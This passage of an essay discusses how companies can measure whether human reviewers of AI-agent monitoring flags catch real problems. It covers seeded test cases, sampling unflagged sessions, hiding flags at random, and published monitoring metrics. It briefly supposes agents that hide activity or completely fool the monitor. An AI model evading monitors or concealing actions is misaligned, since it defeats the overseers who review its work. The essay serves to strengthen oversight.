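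If 4% of the 50 transcripts a reviewer of AI agents read each week were seeded, the reviewer would see two seeded transcripts a week and take about a year to reach 100. A company could judge its team as a whole much sooner by pooling its reviewers' results.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in these tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so the scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

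One reason is that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 34% of a sample as containing a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The flaws may not matter much. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that removing threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A staged agent log could have similar giveaways, such as a user's request that no real employee would write.

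The people who run the tests can distort the results too. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that its own local staff had run at 40 airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), Government Accountability Office testimony to the US Senate, reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of those airports. A company should therefore have someone outside the review team write and place its seeded cases.

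### Seeded cases change what reviewers expect

Projected threats are also meant to keep screeners alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners detected threats better in a set of bags with many threats, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where threats were rare again.

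Some of this improvement comes from a greater readiness to see a threat. Chen and Howe tested whether adding images with known targets would work better than having two people read every image. Volunteers searched for a letter T and, in a second experiment, for fuzzy discs resembling tumours. The added images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. Two of the earlier experiments that Chen and Howe review, including the one with airport screeners, did find that people became better at this.

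Staged problems would make reviewers of AI agents expect guilt more often. The 1,090 flags in the million-session example include 90 real problems. If the company adds 100 staged ones, problems will rise from 8% to 16% of the queue, and a reviewer who can't recognise the staged cases will be right to become more suspicious of every flag. To keep the share at 8%, the company would also have to add about 1,100 harmless cases, which would roughly double the queue. Adding ten staged problems and 110 harmless cases instead would keep the same share and lengthen the queue by only 11%.

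Telling reviewers after each verdict whether the case was staged would correct their expectations, but it could also reassure them too much. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no projected threat.

Measuring judgment also requires harmless seeded cases, because a reviewer who confirms every flag will catch every staged problem. Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that a detection rate depends partly on the decision criterion, meaning how readily a reviewer reports a problem. To identify reviewers who confirm flags automatically, the company could attach "possible attempt to hide activity" to a routine cleanup. It should also give some real concealment a harmless summary, because the planted errors in Microsoft's phishing trial misled analysts mainly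 when the machine wrongly cleared an email.

Seeded cases may do little to help reviewers catch kinds of problems that the cases don't include. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of bags, and people missed just as many of the rare guns. Reviewers who see many staged log deletions may be no more alert to a copied password file.

### Reading activity that nobody flagged

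A company can stage only the problems that someone has thought of. To estimate how many real problems its monitor misses, including unfamiliar ones, it has to read a random sample of unflagged activity. If a problem occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that a sample of *n* sessions contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing none.

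| Chance that the sample contains a problem | Sessions to read if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Sessions to read if 1 in 100,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 90% | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 95% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

At the Google analysts' median pace of three minutes and 23 seconds per case, one person would need about ten months to read 30,000 sessions and more than eight years to read 300,000. The right-hand column is closer to the million-session example, because the monitor has already removed 90 of the 100 bad sessions.

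A smaller sample can still put an upper limit on how much the monitor misses. If a reviewer reads *n* unflagged sessions and finds no problems, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean sessions, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 1,000 missed problems among the 998,910 unflagged sessions.

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every problem, which is unlikely when problems are so rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening, found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. Adding staged problems to the sample can help correct for this. If reviewers catch 60% of the staged problems and also find three real ones, the best estimate is that the sample contained five real ones.

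A company can save time by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose half of the ten missed problems are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged sessions. A random sample of 6,000 from that group would have at least a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a session in which the agent completely fooled the monitor will have a low score, so the company should also sample the rest of the unflagged sessions.

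The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened. It recommends checking more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the results to improve the system and the reviewers' training.

### Hiding the flag at random

A reviewer who wrongly accuses an agent in a seeded case might have done so without the flag. To measure the flag's own effect, the company has to hide it from some reviewers at random and compare their verdicts with those of reviewers who saw it. For harmless cases, the comparison is

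effect of the flag = share called real problems with the flag − share called real problems without it

The company should make the same comparison for real problems, where a positive result means that the flag helps. Suppose the flag raises the share of harmless cases that end in a false accusation from 20% to 30%, and the share of real problems that reviewers catch from 70% to 90%. Across the 1,090 flags, reviewers would make 100 more false accusations and catch 18 more real problems. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false accusation, the company should keep the flag even though it misleads people.

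The experiment can keep the justified part of this effect small by telling all reviewers that the monitor flagged every case and how often its flags are right. The company would then hide the words "possible attempt to hide activity" from one group and the score from both. If every case has the same label, the words add almost no evidence, so nearly all of the remaining difference between the groups is anchoring. This version doesn't measure the effect of knowing that a machine picked out the case. To measure that, the company would have to mix in unflagged sessions, ask reviewers for probabilities, and subtract the change that the flag justifies.

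The number of verdicts needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares being compared. Detecting a rise in false accusations from 20% to 30% takes about 300 verdicts on harmless cases in each group. A rise to 40% would take about 80 per group, and a rise to 25% about 1,100. At 50 harmless cases a week, 600 verdicts would take 12 weeks. The software should assign each case separately, so that strict and lenient reviewers contribute to both groups.

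The company can get reference answers that the flag hasn't influenced by adding staged cases to the queue or by asking a separate panel to judge the sessions without the monitor's label. Real problems are too rare in most queues to give a precise result, so the company would have to stage many problem cases.

Hiding a label could lead a reviewer to miss a real problem. The software can limit this risk by revealing the label once the reviewer has recorded a verdict, and a colleague can check any case the reviewer then wants to reopen. The EDPS also suggests having people record their own decision first when the task isn't urgent, to detect automation bias.

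Organisations have already run similar experiments. The Colorado child-protection trial withheld risk scores at random while teams handled real reports. EDPS describes another, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals worked on hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI's recommendations and some without. Those with recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

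### What companies publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't yet judge how well monitoring works at Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about reviewing their agents' actions afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up records of an agent doing harm.

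GovAI's main objection is that Anthropic reported how often monitors flagged these attacks, but not how often the attacks got through the later filters to a person. Anthropic's reports from April and August 2026 include some tests of those filters, which fill part of the gap. GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of AI output they monitor in each type of use
- the share of test attacks that reach human reviewers
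- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making the test attacks resemble real ones, since the results mean little otherwise.

The second and third figures would show where attacks are missed. If 72% of test attacks reach a reviewer and reviewers escalate 70% of those, the system catches about half. But reviewers could score 100% by escalating everything, so companies should also publish how often reviewers escalate harmless test cases.

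### What European rules ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew could be wrong.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment published in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include recruitment and biometric identification. For AI built into products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. A monitor that only watches a company's own coding agents probably falls outside both groups, so Article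 14 may never cover the reviewer of the deleted log files.

The EDPS's 2025 paper is more specific, though it gives advice and doesn't interpret the law. In it, the EDPS criticises the assumptions that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a decision isn't automated if a person approves it, and that human oversight can make up for a defective system. The EDPS also doubts that people always have the time, authority and information to overrule a machine, and calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works.

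Article 14 does not require seeded cases, random samples of unflagged activity or random withholding of flags. EDPS recommends threat image projection to keep people alert and describes how to sample a system's decisions, but it doesn't propose randomly withholding recommendations as a routine test. GovAI's recommendations cover only seeded attacks, so a company could follow all of them without measuring whether its flags anchor reviewers.
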